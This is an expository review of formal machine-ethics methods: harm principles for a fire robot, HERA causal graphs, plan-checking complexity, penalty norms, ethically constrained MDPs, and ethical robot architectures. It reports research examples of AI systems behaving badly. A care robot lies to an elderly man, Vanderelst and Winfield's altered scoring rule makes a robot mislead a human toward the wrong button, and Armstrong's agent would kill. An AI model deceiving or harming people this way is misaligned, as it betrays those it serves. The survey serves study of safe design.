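The bottom row is a dilemma in which every plan fails Harm Avoidance. The principle permits a harm only if it occurs under every plan. Some plans prevent the injuries and others prevent the damage, so neither harm is permitted. But no plan can prevent both, because preventing each requires a different first action. The principle doesn't account for harms that can be avoided individually but not together.

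The results also depend on how the designer classifies the damage, even if the fire and the robot are exactly the same. Remove Harm requires extinguishing first only if the damage counts as already present at the start. If the designer instead treated it as absent at the start and as the result of delay, it would be a new harm, like the injuries. No New Harm would then permit no plan when both harms count, and Remove Harm would permit every plan.

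### What separates the principles

Limarga and colleagues say that most earlier studies formalised principles by intuition and gave no way to check the result or to choose among the principles. They therefore propose 15 properties that a principle may or may not have, eight from the ethics literature and seven from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a decision.

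Six of the properties do not separate the principles at all, because all five principles have them. One of these is Consequential Equivalence, which requires the same verdict on any two plans that end in the same state. The other five (Iteration, Cut, Chernoff, Sen and Arrow) concern what happens when the set of available plans changes. The remaining nine separate the principles:

| Property | What it requires | Principles that have it |
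|---|---|---|
| Maximal Welfare | No available plan is better than a permitted one | Utilitarianism |
| Consistency Preservation | If any plans are available, at least one is permitted | Utilitarianism |
| Beneficence | Every permitted plan improves on the start | Hedonism |
| Independence | A permitted plan stays permitted whatever the alternatives | Hedonism |
| Aggregationism | Any plan at least as good as a permitted one is permitted | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |
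| Aizerman | Removing forbidden plans does not make another forbidden plan permitted | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |
| Positive Responsibility | Plans that make the same new facts true get the same verdict | No New Harm |
| Negative Responsibility | Plans that keep the same old facts true get the same verdict | Remove Harm |
| Harmlessness | A plan is permitted if it leaves no harm that some permitted plan avoids | No New Harm, Remove Harm, Harm Avoidance |

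Some of these checks are weak. Beneficence repeats the definition of hedonism, so showing that hedonism satisfies it confirms very little. Limarga and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no representation result, meaning a proof that some set of properties picks out exactly one principle.

Consistency Preservation and Aizerman are more useful because they expose behaviour that a designer might not expect. With a working extinguisher, the robot for which injury and damage both count has no permitted plan. If the extinguisher breaks, every remaining plan leads to damage, so Harm Avoidance no longer forbids plans for causing it, and the robot may evacuate the building. Losing an ability that it was forbidden to use has made evacuation permissible, which is strange for a safety rule. Utilitarianism never behaves like this, but it has the drawback of always permitting some plan, however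 terrible all the options are.

Consequential Equivalence deserves more suspicion than it gets. The situation calculus records a plan's whole history, but none of the five principles uses it. If two plans end in the same state, they get the same verdict, even if the robot injures and then heals someone in one plan and nobody is hurt in the other. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact such as "someone was harmed", which becomes true when harm occurs and stays true. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) deals with histories directly. It expresses an agent's values, in order of priority, as formulas in linear temporal logic, which can state that something always holds or eventually happens.

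### HERA and causal graphs

Causes are central to HERA, a software library whose name comes from "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", whereas none of Limarga and colleagues' principles depends on whether the robot caused a harm. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents the library, which they designed to evaluate one situation under several principles at once. They argue that an action that passes several principles may be acceptable to more people, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a human when its principles conflict.

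The designer describes a situation as a graph in which actions lead to consequences. Each consequence is either true or false, and an equation determines its value from the actions and the other consequences. The designer also supplies a utility for each action and consequence, and the intentions behind each action. In one example, an overloaded boat will sink with four people on board unless the crew throws the biggest one into the sea. The equations are:

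- sinks := ¬throw
- big person dies := throw ∨ sinks
- other three die := sinks

The program finds causes by changing the graph. An event is a "but-for" cause of an outcome if both occur and the outcome would not have occurred with the event switched off. If "throw" is switched off, the boat sinks and the big person dies anyway, so throwing this person overboard is not a but-for cause of the death.

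The 2017 paper applies three principles to the boat, a runaway trolley, and a care robot that lies to an elderly man to make him exercise. The utilitarian principle requires throwing the big person overboard, diverting the trolley and lying, because each has a higher total utility than refraining. The Pareto principle forbids an option only if another option dominates it (is better in some respect and worse in none). It permits both acting and refraining in the trolley and lying cases, because each option avoids something bad that the other causes. In the boat case it forbids refraining, because the big person dies either way and throwing them overboard saves the other three. The principle of double effect forbids only the lie, because the man's false belief is the means to his health.

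Under the but-for test, the crew does not count as having caused the death on the boat. This verdict should worry a designer, because the same reasoning would clear anyone who kills a person already certain to die. Lindner and colleagues note that more elaborate definitions of causation exist for such cases, but considered the simple one sufficient for their purposes.

HERA also reports which condition an action violates. The team's robot, IMMANUEL, explains the violation in a sentence, for example that lying would use a bad means.

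The library can also represent uncertainty about values. In a deliberately silly example, a robot can kill three people or bake them a cake, but does not know whether deaths and cakes are good or bad. It starts by treating the four combinations as equally likely, and assumes that people praise good things with probability 0.8 and bad things with probability 0.2, and condemn bad things with probability 0.8 and good things with probability 0.2. After seeing someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 that the utilitarian principle permits baking and 0.2 that it permits killing. Under the Pareto principle, these probabilities are 0.96 and 0.36, because that principle often permits both actions.

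This update changes what the robot treats as valuable but not the arrows of the graph. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, says HERA's main weakness is that a person has to build the causal model in advance and the robot cannot revise it in a new environment. The 2017 paper lists the same limitation and leaves learning the causes to future work.

### How hard a plan is to judge

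A graph with two options takes almost no time to evaluate. Plans are different, because a plan with many steps has far more alternatives. In their 2019 paper, Lindner and colleagues worked out how the difficulty of judging a plan grows with its size under six principles:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Complexity of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no action in it is bad in itself | polynomial time |
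| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not have avoided any final harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no final harm is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it meets the deontological and instrumental tests, with good aims and a positive total | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable state has a higher utility | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | no alternative plan would have avoided any final harm | PSPACE-complete |

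Checking a plan against deontology takes polynomial time, the easiest of these classes, because the program reads through the plan once and looks up each action. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof that a plan fails would be a harm and a list of actions whose omission would have prevented it. Finding that list may mean trying every subset of the actions, and a plan of 20 actions has more than a million subsets. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though possibly only after an exponentially long time. "Complete" means that a problem is at least as hard as any other in its class.

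Lindner and colleagues show why it is necessary to check every subset of an effect's occurrences. Suppose a plan makes an object visible by both switching on a lamp and lighting a candle. Removing the illumination from either action alone changes nothing, because the other still lights the room, so it must be removed from both to show that illumination was the means. Removing every occurrence of an effect does not always work either. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while deleting only one changes it.

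Under the utilitarian principle, judging even a single-action plan can be as hard as planning itself. The proof takes any planning problem and adds two new facts worth one point each, with everything else worth nothing. One new action makes the first fact true at any time. Another makes the second fact true, but only once the original problem's goal has been reached. The plan that uses only the first new action scores one point. It is permissible unless another plan scores two, which is possible exactly when the original problem has a solution.

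These results are relevant to the fire robot because the Asimovian principle has the same definition as Harm Avoidance. It also permits no plan in either the trolley or the footbridge case. Limarga and colleagues assume that the set of admissible plans is already given. This causes no difficulty with 15 plans, but ten actions, each performed at most once, would produce nearly ten million. The complexity classes describe the worst case as problems grow, so a robot with only a few options can still apply any of these principles.

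Despite their similar names, "do no harm" and No New Harm also differ on failures to prevent harm. If the fire robot puts out the fire and ignores the employees, its plan passes "do no harm", because they would also have been injured if it had done nothing. The plan fails No New Harm, because nobody was injured at the start and another plan would have protected them. Limarga and colleagues present No New Harm as a rule against actively causing harm, but their definition also rules out failing to prevent it.

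### An aircraft with no good plan

Bringsjord's hospital robots were supposed to stop and wait for people when they could not determine whether an action was permissible. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, so Dennis, Fisher and colleagues gave an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft the ability to compare its available plans and carry out the most ethical one (*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, 2013). They developed the method further in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016).

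The designers supply ethical principles, such as one against harming humans, and rules that grade how severe each violation is. Lindner and colleagues describe the 2016 version as ordering plans by their worst violations. Suppose an aircraft is losing power. Landing at one site would endanger a person, and landing at the other would mean leaving the assigned airspace, breaking a fence and wrecking the aircraft. Comparing the worst violations selects the second site, although it involves three violations instead of one. Nallur describes the method as choosing the plan that violates the fewest ethical concerns, but that rule would select the first site.

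Dennis and colleagues then used model checking, which automatically searches every possible run of a system for violations of a stated property. They verified that the agent behaves unethically only when no more ethical plan is available. This guarantee is more realistic than a proof that the agent never does wrong, and it covers every run of the model, whereas test flights could only sample them.

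The property covers only the plans available to the agent. If the planning software offers two landing sites with people on them and misses an empty field nearby, the agent still satisfies the property by choosing the less crowded site. The check also takes the severity ranking as given. Nallur objects that the method assumes a single context, foreseen in advance, and only one applicable plan. The objection about context is reasonable, since a ranking suited to open countryside may not suit an airport. But it is hard to see how the method assumes a single plan when the agent's purpose is to choose among several.

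### Norms with penalties

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, also expect agents to break norms at times, for example during a rescue, but they measure violations in points. Their planner uses answer set programming, and its norms come from the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, which Gelfond and Lobo published in 2008. In this language a rule permits, forbids or requires an action under stated conditions. Rules are either defeasible or strict, and a strict rule has no exceptions. Tummala and Inclezan add a statement that attaches a penalty to a rule:

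- r6(L): obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)
- penalty(r6(L), 3)

The first line requires a car to stop at location L if pedestrians are crossing there. The second adds three penalty points for each time step at which the rule applies and the car breaks it. One rule can have several penalties. For example, the penalty for speeding is one point if the car exceeds the limit by less than 10 mph, two points for 10 to 19 mph, and three points for 20 mph or more.

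This design distinguishes overridden norms from violated ones, a distinction that was hard to draw in Bonevac's treatment of Chisholm's puzzle. An overridden rule carries no penalty. When a plan violates a rule, the solver outputs the rule, the penalty points and the time step.

In non-emergency mode, the planner minimises the total penalty first and the travel time second, and in emergency mode it reverses the order. In one example, a self-driving car has to cross a small town where a school bus has stopped on one road. The emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points, three for passing a "Do not enter" sign and twelve for speeding on four roads. The non-emergency plan takes a different route, waits for the bus, and arrives after 67 units with no penalty.

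Each mode ranks time and penalties lexicographically, so in an emergency, saving one unit of time outweighs any number of penalty points. A very large penalty for endangering pedestrians would therefore not protect them by itself. Tummala and Inclezan do raise that penalty, to 50 points in their example, but they protect pedestrians with a separate constraint that rejects any plan with a penalty marked as high. The 50 then serves as a label, and any other distinctive number would work. For trolley-like cases in which every plan harms someone, the people in charge can replace the constraint with an instruction to minimise high penalties before anything else.

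They compared the planner with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan in two simulated domains. The earlier planner has a "risky" mode that ignores norms and looks for the shortest plan. In the Rooms domain, an agent moves through nine rooms with locked doors, one-way doors and fires, under norms such as not using its badge more than three times. The new planner solved each of the 14 scenarios in under half a second, while the earlier one took between two and four seconds.

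The Traffic Norms domain has 14 locations, 11 norms and a choice of speeds for every road. The new planner took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds with six possible speeds and 12.6 to 18.6 seconds with eleven, while the old one took less than two seconds. Making the solver ignore rules about physically impossible actions cut the new planner's times to between 2.6 and 6 seconds. The new planner was slower, but it chose speeds more sensibly and stopped for people. In several scenarios the old planner found a shorter plan because its car did not stop for pedestrians or school buses.

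One of these scenarios shows how much the penalties leave out. Pedestrians are crossing at the end of a road with a 25 mph limit. In emergency mode, the old planner's car drives through the crossing, while the new planner's car stops, but only after approaching at 85 mph. The pedestrian norm applies only at the crossing, and the domain description doesn't include braking distances. The planner also ranks 65 mph and 85 mph equally on that road, because both speeds count as taking five units of time and both carry a three-point penalty. Tummala and Inclezan intend to refine the penalties with experts in ethics, but this fault is in the description of driving.

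## A moral constraint on a Markov decision process

Tummala and Inclezan's planner protects pedestrians by rejecting dangerous plans before it compares the rest. The same idea works in a numerical framework, where outcomes are uncertain and the computer looks for a policy instead of a fixed plan. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) proposed computing the best policy for a task from among those that satisfy a moral constraint.

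They call the result an ethically compliant autonomous system. It has three parts:

- The decision-making model D, here an MDP, describes the task. For a self-driving car it contains the map, the possible speeds and the travel times, but no ethics.
- The ethical context E holds the information needed to judge behaviour, such as a list of forbidden states.
- The moral principle ρ is a function that takes a policy and returns "moral" or "immoral".

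The system then solves this problem:

maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

Here V^π is the expected discounted reward for the task alone. Because the parts are separate, a designer can change the ethical context without changing the map. Svegliato and colleagues contrast this with Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a program that approves or blocks each action individually. A governor checks only the next step, so it may let a robot drive into a place where every available action is bad. A constraint on the whole policy also covers later steps.

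### Counting what the agent does

The solver works with a linear program, in which a computer maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. If γ is 0.9 and the agent takes an action once, five steps after the start, that action contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The program is:

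maximise Σ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), summed over all s, a and s′, subject to

- Σ μ(s′, a′), summed over a′, = d(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a), summed over s and a, for every state s′
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a
- c(μ)

The sum being maximised is the expected reward. The published formula omits the probabilities P from this sum, which must be a mistake. The equation ensures that the agent acts in a state only as often as it starts there, with probability d(s′), or arrives there from another state. The last line, c(μ), is the moral principle rewritten as a condition on the occupancy measures. Without that line, the formulation is a standard way to solve an MDP.

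The agent turns the solution into a policy by choosing each action in proportion to its occupancy measure in that state. If the delivery robot never returns to the kerb, then μ(fast) + μ(wait) = 1 there. Waiting adds 10 seconds. If the designer assigns one penalty point to crossing fast and allows at most 0.25 expected points, the solver sets μ(fast) to 0.25. The robot therefore crosses fast one time in four, at random, and loses 7.5 seconds on average.

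Svegliato and colleagues also describe getting a deterministic policy by picking the action with the highest occupancy measure in each state. This can break the constraint. With a tolerance of 0.6, the solver sets μ(fast) to 0.6, so the robot would always cross fast and its expected penalty would be 1.

### Three moral theories as constraints

The paper encodes simplified versions of three moral theories, each as a linear constraint. Divine command theory holds that an action is right or wrong according to what a divine being commands or forbids. Its ethical context is a set F of forbidden states, and a moral policy has no chance of entering any of them:

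P(f | s, π(s)) = 0 for every state s and every f in F

In the linear program this becomes P(f | s, a) μ(s, a) = 0 for every s, a and f.

The formalization keeps the absoluteness of divine commands but leaves out positive commands and the divine being. The example code on the npm page for the team's software library, *morality*, creates a "DivineCommandTheory" from the numbers 0, 4 and 10. These stand for three cells of a grid, and any secular list of prohibited states would look the same.

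Absolute prohibitions are also hard to combine with probabilities. If a collision is a forbidden state, the delivery robot may not cross fast, because that carries a 0.001 chance of hitting someone. But if waiting leaves a chance of one in a billion, waiting is forbidden too. To get any policy, the designer would have to round that chance down to zero. The rounding is a moral judgement about acceptable risk, and it would be part of the decision-making model, which the paper calls amoral.

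The second theory, W. D. Ross's account of prima facie duties, recognises several basic duties that can conflict. The context consists of a set of duties, a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s, and a tolerance τ. A policy is moral if its expected total penalty is within the tolerance:

Σ d(s) J^π(s) ≤ τ, summed over s

J^π(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) [penalties for the duties neglected in s′ + J^π(s′)], summed over s′

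This keeps Ross's idea that there are many duties and none is absolute. But for Ross a weightier duty overrides a duty, whereas here a faster journey can override it. The solver will break duties whenever that saves time, up to the limit the tolerance sets.

The linear program also enforces a weaker condition than this definition, because the definition counts every penalty in full while occupancy measures discount later ones. With γ = 0.9, neglecting a duty at step 20 counts 12 percent as much as neglecting it at the start.

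Virtue ethics asks what a virtuous person would do. Its context is a set of trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions performed by a moral exemplar. The function α(s, a) is true if at least one trajectory includes action a in state s, and a moral policy must satisfy:

α(s, π(s)) is true for every state s

The robot copies what the exemplar did without representing why. It can also follow one trajectory to a junction and another from there, and so drive a route that no exemplar drove. If there is a state that no exemplar visited, no action in that state counts as virtuous, so every policy is immoral under the definition. The linear version is less strict because it ignores states that the agent never reaches.

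That version is also flawed, because it caps μ(s, a) at 1 for every action an exemplar performed. A car that has parked at its destination stays there at every later step, so with γ = 0.9 its occupancy measure for staying can approach 10, and the constraint, read literally, forbids parking. A higher cap would fix this.

Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that their encodings may miss nuances of the theories. The constraints are easier to assess if we drop the philosophical names and call them a ban, a budget and a list of approved actions. All three are useful to an engineer, whether or not the budget captures Ross's theory.

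### What the constraints cost a car

A constraint can make the agent worse at its task. Svegliato and colleagues measure the loss as the "price of morality", the largest difference in any state between the value of the best moral policy and that of the best policy without the constraint:

ψ = max over s of |V^π(s) for the best moral policy − V^π(s) for the best unconstrained policy|

A simulated car made three journeys through a city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. On each road the car could drive at the limit ("normal speed"), 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it. It met heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2 and light traffic otherwise. Its reward depended only on time.

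In the ban, "hazardous" states were those at high speed, and "inconsiderate" states were those at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. The duties were careful operation, which the car neglected in any of those states, and smooth operation, which it neglected by driving slowly in light traffic. Cautious exemplars drove at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. Proactive exemplars avoided highways and places full of students. The table gives the price as a percentage of the unconstrained policy's value:

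| Constraint | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hazardous states | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Ban on hazardous and inconsiderate states | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue, cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue, cautious and proactive exemplars | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

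The unconstrained car always speeds, so the first row shows the loss from obeying the speed limit. A tolerance of 9 makes the loss smaller on every journey, because it lets the car speed on its first road some of the time. The ban on both kinds of state (divine command theory) and the cautious exemplars (virtue ethics) produce identical losses because they leave the same best speeds available, so here the two theories are two ways of specifying the same rule.

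The bottom row contradicts the paper's definition of virtue. Under that definition, an action needs support from only one trajectory, so adding proactive exemplars should give the car more options and could never raise the figure. The figures make sense only if the car had to be cautious and proactive at once. They also depend heavily on the map, since the same requirement gives 30.28 percent on one journey and 94.43 percent on another.

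The team's earlier *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a library robot with duties to stay quiet and keep its distance from people. The robot took a longer path to meet these duties, which reduced its performance on the task by 15.2 percent. A designer can use such figures to see how much a constraint hinders the task, but they don't measure how much good it does.

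### Seven experts and two ways to specify a limit

Svegliato and colleagues also ran a user study with seven experts in planning and robotics, who had experience with MDPs but not with ethics. Each expert completed two tasks in random order, both of which involved making a car meet the same requirements. In one task they edited the reward function, and in the other they declared duties, penalties and a tolerance. The car was never to drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. It could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per journey in expectation.

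Every policy built from declared duties had exactly one violation and was the fastest policy that met the requirements. Most of the policies built from edited rewards failed. Some were faster but broke the limit, while others kept to it but wasted time. Development took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 minutes with rewards.

The crossing robot shows why the reward task was difficult. Its behaviour flips at a penalty of 10 seconds per fast crossing, so no penalty makes it cross fast exactly one time in four. Setting a tolerance of 0.25 produces that rate directly. The experts' car also had to meet its limit from every starting point in the city, and a penalty that produced one violation on one journey could produce none or several on another.

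The comparison therefore favored the constraint, because "at most once in expectation" already allows some tolerance. The errors are still good evidence, since all seven experts got the duties right and the failures with rewards follow a pattern that has a mathematical explanation. The times are weaker evidence, because a mean gap of 21 minutes across seven people totals 147 minutes, and one or two slow participants could account for most of that.

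No participant used a logic-based framework, so the study provides no evidence that constraints on an MDP are easier to write than deontic rules. The study also didn't test the harder task of working out what the moral requirements are, because participants were given them.

### The case against logic and against blended rewards

Svegliato and colleagues reject logics in a single sentence, arguing that they are hard to use as autonomous systems become more complex. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (2021), Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein add that nuanced behaviour becomes difficult to specify in logic and that environments involving chance pose unsolved problems. Both papers cite *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016).

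Abel and colleagues complained that an agent using a particular rule-based architecture cannot reason about any condition missing from its knowledge base. An ethically compliant car has the same limitation with any state missing from F. Svegliato and colleagues themselves imagine a car whose ethical framework covers pedestrians but not wildlife, and suggest that the owner's manual should disclose this. The argument about chance is better, since the deontic logics of the hospital robots had no probabilities.

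Logic can also supply the constraint. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) maximise an MDP's reward subject to an obligation written in a probabilistic deontic logic. One of their norms requires a robot to have at least a 0.85 probability of avoiding a hazard until it reaches a goal. Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the norm and changes one action at a time, considering only actions that keep the probability high enough.

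The algorithm has a weaker guarantee of optimality than a linear program, which always finds the best policy that its constraints allow. The algorithm stops when no single permitted change improves the policy, even if a better policy exists. This happened on a test MDP with only six states, and with random exploration added, the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs for this kind of norm.

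Makarova and Abbas's proof that every change preserves the norm also has a gap. The algorithm checks a new action using the old policy's success probabilities. An action that leaves the robot in place can therefore pass the check, even though a robot that always took it would never reach the goal.

Blended rewards, which combine the task and the ethics in one total, face two objections. Small changes to the reward can cause large changes in behaviour, as they do for the crossing robot when the penalty passes 10 seconds. The designer must also convert moral wrongs into units of task performance. A constraint avoids that conversion, but the version for duties still combines careless driving and slow driving in one total. Knoks and Slavkovik favour giving morality its own reward function, separate from the task's. They also point out that promises and harms are reasons of different kinds, which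 one number cannot show. A separate moral reward function keeps ethics apart from the task but still combines these reasons in one number.

A newer experiment seems to favour blended rewards. In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, with norms in a strict order of priority. They trained one agent on a blended reward, the task reward minus a moral cost, and two others to maximise the task reward subject to a limit on that cost. The blended agent had the highest moral score in all 14 reported comparisons, from 0.786 to 0.996 out of 1. The better of the constrained agents scored between 0.470 and 0.906, and the other did worse than random actions in 13 of the 14.

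This result is a reason not to expect a learning algorithm to respect a constraint just because the problem contains one. It is weaker evidence against the linear program, which computes its policy from a known model instead of learning by trial and error. The scoring also favored the blended agent, because the moral cost in its reward uses the same weights as the final score. Once the cost is within the limit, a constrained agent has no incentive to reduce it further.

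### Other people's interests

None of the three original constraints represents how well anyone else's life is going. Nashed and colleagues therefore added an explicit moral community, meaning the set of agents whose interests count. For each member i, the designer supplies a set of states and a value function Vᵢ, which gives the member's expected future reward in each state. The designer may also supply the probabilities that the system's own actions will change a member's state. Three further moral principles use this information:

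- Veil of ignorance: |V^π(s) − Vᵢ(sᵢ)| ≤ τ whenever s and sᵢ match in everything outside the "veil", a list of features such as which lane a car is in.
- Golden Rule: no action of the system may lower any member's expected value by more than τ.
- Act utilitarianism: the sum of the members' expected values after the chosen action must be within τ of the highest sum that any available action offers.

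John Rawls used the veil of ignorance to ask which principles people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Here it requires near-equality, and since the others' values are fixed inputs, the system can meet this requirement only by changing its own. The Golden Rule becomes a limit on harm and leaves out how the agent would want others to treat it.

Nashed and colleagues tested the principles on cars merging from two lanes into one. A car with right of way can continue or let another car in. Every car loses one point per time step until it merges. The moral community consists of all the other nearby vehicles, so the utilitarian sum leaves out the car's own passengers, even though utilitarianism counts everyone affected.

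Modelling other agents takes a lot of computation. For a system with 100 states and two actions, and four other agents with 100 states each, the paper's worst-case formula for the Golden Rule gives about 2.4 billion operations. In practice, the team generated policies for problems of about this size in under a second, because most transitions are impossible and the program can skip them.

The quality of the models matters more than the speed. When the team replaced the information about how the car affects others with uniform probabilities, leaving the car no information about those effects, both the Golden Rule and act utilitarianism allowed it to continue every time, even with zero tolerance.

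### When every policy is immoral

A constraint may exclude every policy. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable, and advise developers to rethink it and to change the task model or the ethical context if that is safe. The lane-merging results show how often this can happen. The table lists the tolerances that produce each kind of policy, considering only policies without randomness for the veil of ignorance:

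| Principle | No permissible policy | Always let others in | Depends on the state | Always continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
| Golden Rule | never | never | below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, extra accident risk | below 0.50 | never | never | 0.50 and above |
| Veil over lane | below 1.69 | never | never | 1.69 and above |
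| Veil over movement | below 1.50 | never | never | 1.50 and above |
| Veil over both | below 1.78 | never | never | 1.78 and above |

Act utilitarianism always permits some action, because at least one has the highest sum. The Golden Rule, in the version with extra accident risk, produces no policy when every action in some state endangers another driver too much. Nashed and colleagues regard this unrealizability as a benefit, because it makes developers ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution at all. They count its absence partly against act utilitarianism.

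That is a good argument at the design stage, when an engineer can abandon the project, but it is less persuasive for a machine that must compute a new policy while operating. An infeasible program would have left Dennis and colleagues' failing aircraft without a landing site. Methods that choose the least bad policy avoid this problem.

The problem also gets worse as the specification becomes more demanding. *Bounded Morality* (2026) assigns a value of minus infinity to any plan that violates a rule, and shows that the set of permitted plans tends to shrink as the agent considers more people and a longer future. It calls the case where no permitted plan remains "moral infeasibility". Svegliato and colleagues suggest settling conflicts between stakeholders by requiring a policy to satisfy all their moral principles, which can shrink the set further but cannot enlarge it.

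Raising the tolerance, the obvious remedy, never produces a compromise in the last four rows of the table. With no moral constraint, the car also follows "always continue". In the version with extra accident risk, the car has no policy at a tolerance of 0.49, and at 0.50 it drives exactly as it would without the constraint.

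## Ethics written into a utility or reward function

A moral constraint can leave a machine with no permitted policy. A designer can avoid this by instead putting ethics into the quantity the machine maximises, so that every option gets a score and at least one has the highest. Somebody then has to decide how much a harm, a broken norm or a kind act counts relative to the machine's task.

### A robot that simulates before it acts

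Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, gave a small humanoid robot an "Ethical Layer" that checks the robot's options before it moves. About once a second, the controller generates a few places to go. A simulation module predicts where the robot and a nearby human would end up for each option, and an evaluation module turns each prediction into one number. The layer enforces the option with the highest number if that number exceeds the next highest by at least 0.2.

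A second, slower robot played the human. One of two marked positions in the arena counted as dangerous, and the safety of anyone d metres from it was:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives a safety value of about 0.08 at the dangerous position, 0.5 at 25 centimetres from it and almost 1 at a metre. The scoring follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans first, obey them second and preserve itself third. If the human's predicted safety is 0.75 or less, the score equals that value. Above 0.75, the score combines the robot's own safety with a bonus for obeying an order or a penalty for disobeying it, and obedience changes the score by more than the robot's own safety can.

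The same code ran in four experiments. In the first, the robot's default goal was the dangerous position and the human stood still, so the robot went to the safe position. In the second, the human ordered the robot to the dangerous position and it went. In the third, the human walked towards the danger and the robot blocked the way, although this took it closer to the danger than the human was. In the fourth, the human ordered the robot to the safe position and then walked towards the danger. The robot intercepted the human before carrying out the order.

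These results rely on a very simple model of people. The simulated human walks in a straight line and stops whenever the robot comes within half a metre, whereas a real person might walk round it. The threshold of 0.75 also means that a human 40 centimetres from the danger counts as entirely safe.

### Changing one line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how much depends on the line of code that computes the score. They put two buttons on the floor, one correct and one wrong. The robot knew which was which, and the human, again a second robot, walked towards one of them without knowing. The robot could do nothing, go to either button or point to either button. Let q_human and q_robot be numbers that rise with each one's predicted final distance from the wrong button. The team tried three scores:

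- ethical: q = q_human
- competitive: q = q_robot
- aggressive: q = −q_human

The ethical robot waved the human away from the wrong button and otherwise did nothing. The competitive robot went to the correct button itself, even when this blocked the human. The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button whenever the human was heading for the correct one.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that dishonest manufacturers, badly chosen settings and hackers raise "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots. But a logic-based specification is just as easy to reverse as a scoring rule, since deleting the negation sign from O¬fast turns a prohibition on crossing fast into a duty to cross fast. Leaving out explicit ethics would help less than they suggest, because a car has to predict where pedestrians will go in order to avoid them,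 and that ability would still be available to an attacker. Their finding is a better argument for protecting and checking the scoring rule than for leaving ethics out.

Checking is feasible when the rule is simple. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) built an executable model of a similar robot and used model checking to verify that it acts to protect humans from harm if it can. Their language ranks individuals first and outcomes second. They acknowledge that this ranking is too simple for a home robot that must weigh privacy against reporting a problem, and that people must supply the priorities.

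### Learning a hidden utility function

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a machine should treat the correct ethical utility function as an unknown fact and gather evidence about it. They used a partially observable MDP, in which the agent cannot see the state directly. After each action it receives an observation, whose probability depends on the action and the hidden state. The agent keeps a belief b(s), the probability that it assigns to each state s, and a policy's value is the average over those states:

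Σ b(s) V^π(s), summed over s

The true utility function is part of the hidden state, so asking a person what matters is an action like any other, and its value comes from better choices later. The agent's goal stays fixed while its beliefs change. This resolves a problem Stuart Armstrong had raised about agents that maximise a weighted average of possible utility functions. Such an agent may avoid evidence, because evidence changes the weights and therefore the goal.

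In Armstrong's "Cake or Death" problem, a robot can bake one cake, kill three people, or first ask which of these is ethical. It initially considers each equally likely to be the ethical choice. Baking earns 1 if baking is right, killing earns 3 if killing is right, and a wrong choice earns 0. The expected utility is 0.5 for baking, 1.5 for killing and 2 for asking first, so the robot asks. If nobody is there to answer, it kills, because the utilities include no penalty for wrongful killing. Maximizing expected utility cannot correct this flaw, because these utilities define the options the robot is uncertain between.

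The burning-room example is more realistic. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route earns 10, but in a fire it destroys the robot with probability 0.7. This costs 20 if the person values the robot more than the object, and 5 otherwise. The long route avoids the fire and earns 6, but the object burns with probability 0.05, at a cost of 10. Asking which the person values more costs 0.5. If there is a fire, and later rewards count in full, the published values are:

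| Plan | Person values the robot more | Person values the object more | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 | −2.25 |
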